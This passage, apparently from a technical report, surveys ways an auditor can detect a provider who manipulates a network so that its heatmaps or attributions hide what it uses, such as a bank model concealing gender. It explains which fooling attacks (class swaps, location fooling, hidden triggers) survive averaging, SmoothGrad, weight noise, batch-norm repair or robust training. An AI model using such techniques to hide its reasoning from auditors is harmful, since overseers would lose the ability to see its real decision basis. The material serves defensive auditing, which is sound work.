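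The test was easy, though, because each model relied on a single feature and the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, with one important feature in each. AXE would also give a high score to an explanation that named a close substitute for sex, such as being a husband or a wife, even if the model didn't use it. Applied directly to pixels, AXE would compare photographs by their colours at fixed positions, but an elephant can appear anywhere in a photograph. AXE would probably have to compare objects or regions instead, and its usefulness for heatmaps hasn't been shown yet.

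For images, an auditor with query access can run the deletion test, or replace the fire engine with a plausible background to check for a class swap. The altered image should look as natural as possible, because the provider may control how the model responds to damaged images. Baniecki and Biecek describe several defences for LIME and SHAP that, for a similar reason, restrict the artificial inputs to realistic ones. With one of them, an auditor can compare the restricted explanation with the ordinary one, and a large difference suggests a hidden discriminatory model.

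### Several methods on the same weights

An auditor who has the model's weights can run any explanation method, and running more than one is an obvious precaution. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Rieger and Hansen proposed averaging the maps from several methods as a defence against altered images. An attack that targets a single method barely changes the average.

Take the four-pixel picture with the elephant on the left and the fire engine on the right. The honest elephant map is (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the swapped one is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9). Suppose the auditor averages three methods:

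$$\text{one swapped: } (0.63,\ 0.53,\ 0.37,\ 0.37) \qquad \text{two swapped: } (0.37,\ 0.37,\ 0.53,\ 0.63)$$

The average of the explanation maps still highlights the elephant when one map is swapped, but it highlights the fire engine when two are. How well averaging works as a defence therefore depends on how many explanation methods the same retraining fools.

In the experiments by Heo and colleagues, the number of explanation methods fooled at once varied widely. LRP usually exposed a network retrained to fool only Grad-CAM, but averaging explanations across methods would have been useless against the VGG19 network that showed the class swap under all three methods tested. Passive fooling could also affect methods it did not target. Center-mass fooling aimed at LRP on ResNet50 succeeded on 63% of images for LRP, 66% for Grad-CAM and 50% for gradient maps. Anders and colleagues fooled gradient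 maps, input times gradient and integrated gradients with a single manipulated network.

Instead of averaging the maps, an auditor could treat disagreement between them as a warning, but would need to know how much the methods normally disagree on comparable models. Explanation methods can disagree even when nobody has manipulated the model. In an example from *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, four methods explained the same diabetes prediction by the same network. The gradient method ranked a measure of family history highest, whereas SHAP ranked blood glucose highest. Body mass index counted against diabetes in SHAP's explanation but in favor of it in LIME's.

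### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad also takes an average, but with a single method. It adds random noise to an image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$M_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{x+\epsilon_i}$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$. To fool it, a provider has to control the derivatives throughout a neighbourhood of the image instead of at one point.

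Heo and colleagues tried to fool SmoothGrad using Location fooling on VGG19. By the time the maps looked convincingly fooled, the network had lost about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy, compared with about one point in their other experiments. The original network's top-5 accuracy was 90.9%, so an auditor who knew what VGG19 normally achieves would notice the drop. Heo and colleagues conclude that methods which combine gradients from many points are much harder to fool.

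That conclusion rests on one network and one penalty, and other results limit it. Integrated gradients also combine derivatives from many points, yet Anders and colleagues fooled them on smaller images with a loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy. SmoothGrad also wouldn't help against the manipulated bank model. The bank's score is a weighted sum, so its derivatives are the same everywhere, and averaging them over noisy copies of an applicant changes nothing. SmoothGrad makes fooling difficult only if the provider can't easily change the derivatives over a whole region.

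### Looking for traces in the weights

Heo and colleagues tested whether adding noise to a network's weights would reveal or undo the fooling, and it did neither. They tried this because adding a little noise to an image can reveal whether someone has altered it to make a network misclassify it. They compared a ResNet50 network with Location-fooled LRP maps to the original as the noise increased, to see whether the fooled network was more fragile. The accuracy of the two networks fell in much the same way, and the fooling success rate didn't change radically. Heo and colleagues infer that detecting or undoing their manipulation would not be simple, but they tested only this one method on one network.

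Some methods for detecting a related problem, hidden triggers that change a network's predictions, search for unusual patterns in the weights or activations. Noppel expects similar techniques to work on manipulated explanations but lists this as an open question. Fine-pruning, which alternates between removing parts of the network and training it on clean data to eliminate the trigger's effect, is less promising because it assumes that a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger. A network whose explanations highlight the border of every photograph has no trigger and may have no such neurons.

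Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, developed a repair for networks whose heatmaps change when a trigger appears. It relies on batch normalization, a step in many convolutional networks that rescales the activations $z$ of each channel:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \gamma\,\frac{z - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The mean $\hat\mu$, the variance $\hat\sigma^2$, and the learned values $\gamma$ and $\beta$ all come from training, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kadir and colleagues compared manipulated networks with the originals and found that $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stored part of the manipulation. Their repair, which requires no retraining, removes these two values and computes the mean and variance from the images that the auditor is testing.

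The repair was tested on ResNet networks with small photographs and traffic signs. In one attack, the trigger changed only the heatmap, not the prediction. The repair reduced the mean squared error between the manipulated Grad-CAM map and the original network's map from 0.33 to 0.05 on the photographs and from 0.39 to 0.09 on the traffic signs. In a red-herring attack on the photographs, where the trigger also forced a false prediction, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 1% for the network with manipulated Grad-CAM maps. Accuracy on photographs without a trigger stayed at 91%.

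The repair worked less well for gradient maps. On photographs with a trigger, accuracy fell from 82% to 73% after the repair, and on traffic signs it fell from 80% to 10%, though the 10% figure may be an error. The method works best on batches of more than five images because it calculates the mean and variance from the batch.

A more serious limit is that the repair requires a network with batch normalization. The standard VGG19 network, which showed the most complete class swap, has none, and Kadir and colleagues confirmed that attacks also succeed on networks without it. They argue that an attacker who avoided these layers in a network that has them would lose accuracy. But Noppel notes that nobody knows whether the repair works against an attacker who expects it. Kadir and colleagues also didn't test networks whose heatmaps are false for every image, like those Heo and colleagues built.

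### Training for stable explanations

Other researchers have tried to train networks whose explanations are hard to disturb. Baniecki and Biecek describe two such methods from 2023. The first, by Heo, Joo, Moon and two others, uses a penalty that keeps the gradients of neighbouring images pointing in similar directions. The second, by Wicker and colleagues, gives a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input or the weights within set limits can produce a misleading explanation. Wicker and colleagues tested their method on credit data and small medical images, among other datasets.

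Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to make it err, with a smoothing step that blurs the feature maps of an early layer. Together they made gradient maps change less when the researchers added noise to an image. But accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 66.6% on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training alone gave 80.5% on CIFAR-10, so the smoothing did not cause the loss there.

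Stability of this kind concerns changes to the input, not the weights. For a simple model with the score $H(w^\top x)$, Bhusal and colleagues show that the gradient maps $\phi$ of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ can differ by at most

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x)\rVert \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x' - x\rVert$$

The second derivative $H''$ measures how sharply the score curves. The bank's manipulated score doesn't curve, so the right-hand side is zero and every applicant gets the same gradient map. The explanation is as stable as possible but still hides the role of gender.

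Noppel found that ordinary adversarial training was enough to make Grad-CAM maps robust against altered images, but it didn't protect them from a provider who manipulates the network itself. Heo and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet50 network, then applied Location fooling while continuing the adversarial training. The Grad-CAM highlights moved to the border of the image, while accuracy on both ordinary and altered images stayed about the same.

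An auditor can't rely on training that the provider controls, since a dishonest provider can skip it or add a heatmap penalty to it. A guarantee about changes to the weights shows only that similar models have similar explanations. If the provider manipulated the model before anyone computed the guarantee, the guarantee applies to the false explanation. Noppel points out that stable heatmaps can also help an attacker who wants the map to look normal while a trigger changes the prediction.

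People may trust a network more because its explanation maps look better, even if it is less accurate. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps for clothing pictures and CIFAR-10 photographs to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated their trust in the classification on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.14 for those with adversarial training and smoothing. Yet the ordinary networks were about 10 percentage points more accurate on both kinds of image.

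### Projecting explanations onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose to remove the part of the explanation that the provider can choose freely. In the bank's case, this is the part that lies along $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$, a direction in which no two real applicants differ. Removing it from the weights $w$ is called projection:

$$Pw = w - \frac{w \cdot n}{n \cdot n}\,n$$

Here $n \cdot n = 0.4^2 + 1 = 1.16$. The product $w \cdot n$ is 0.04 for the original weights and 1,160.04 for the manipulated ones, and both sets of weights give the same result:

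$$(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) \;\to\; (0.90,\ 0.086,\ 0.034) \;\leftarrow\; (0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000)$$

Income and taxes now split the small weight income originally had, because they always rise together. Gender again accounts for most of the explanation.

The projection, like the manipulation, relies on two models agreeing on all real data. Such models must also agree on how the score changes from one real case to a neighbouring one, so their projected gradient maps are identical, whether the unprojected maps were passively or actively fooled. Like any check that uses only real data, the method can't distinguish a sensitive attribute from a harmless one that always accompanies it.

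Nobody can write down the directions in which real images vary, and these differ from image to image, so Anders and colleagues estimated them in two ways. For handwritten digits and clothing, they took an image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat surface of 30 dimensions through them. This requires neighbours that are slight variations of the image. CIFAR-10 doesn't have these, so they instead trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from the code. Changing the code slightly shows how a realistic image can vary, and the directions of greatest change define the projection. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for larger collections such as ImageNet.

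A provider who expects the projection can train against it. Anders and colleagues tried this with a target shaped like the number 42. The projected maps resembled the target considerably less than ordinary maps did after the same kind of attack, even when the researchers raised the weight of the heatmap penalty from 4 to 9. A provider can change a projected map only by changing how the model responds to real variation, which tends to change its predictions.

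However, the projection depends on a good estimate of the data. Suppose the bank's auditor estimates the tax rate at 41% when it is actually 40%. The original weights still project to about (0.90, 0.086, 0.035), but the manipulated ones now project to (0.90, −8.5, −3.5), and gender looks unimportant again. The larger the weights the bank adds, the smaller the error needed to hide the bias. The estimates for photographs are inexact, so the good results against the number 42 may not hold against a provider who exploits the errors.

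The auditor needs the weights to compute derivatives and a representative dataset to estimate the projection. The data don't need labels and probably don't have to be the provider's own. The experiments covered gradient maps, input times gradient, integrated gradients and LRP, but not Grad-CAM.

### An earlier model or the training data

Detection would be much easier if the auditor had the original model. The auditor could run both versions on the same images and compare the heatmaps, as Heo and colleagues did to measure the success of their attacks. Top-k, Center-mass and active fooling would all show up as large differences, even where the new maps looked plausible by themselves. Comparing the weights would be less informative, because any honest update changes them, and Kadir and colleagues found that even a negligible change in the batch normalization layers can contain an attack.

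An earlier version with unmanipulated explanations may not exist, though. The penalties for Top-k, Center-mass and active fooling use the original network's heatmaps, but the penalty for Location fooling needs only a fixed mask, so a provider could in principle apply it from the start of training. A provider could also hand over an earlier version that already has the same false explanations.

An auditor who has the training data could train several new models of the same design and compare their heatmaps with the provider's. The auditor needs several because two honestly trained models can make similar predictions for different reasons, and would have to learn how much heatmaps vary between such models before treating a difference as evidence of tampering.
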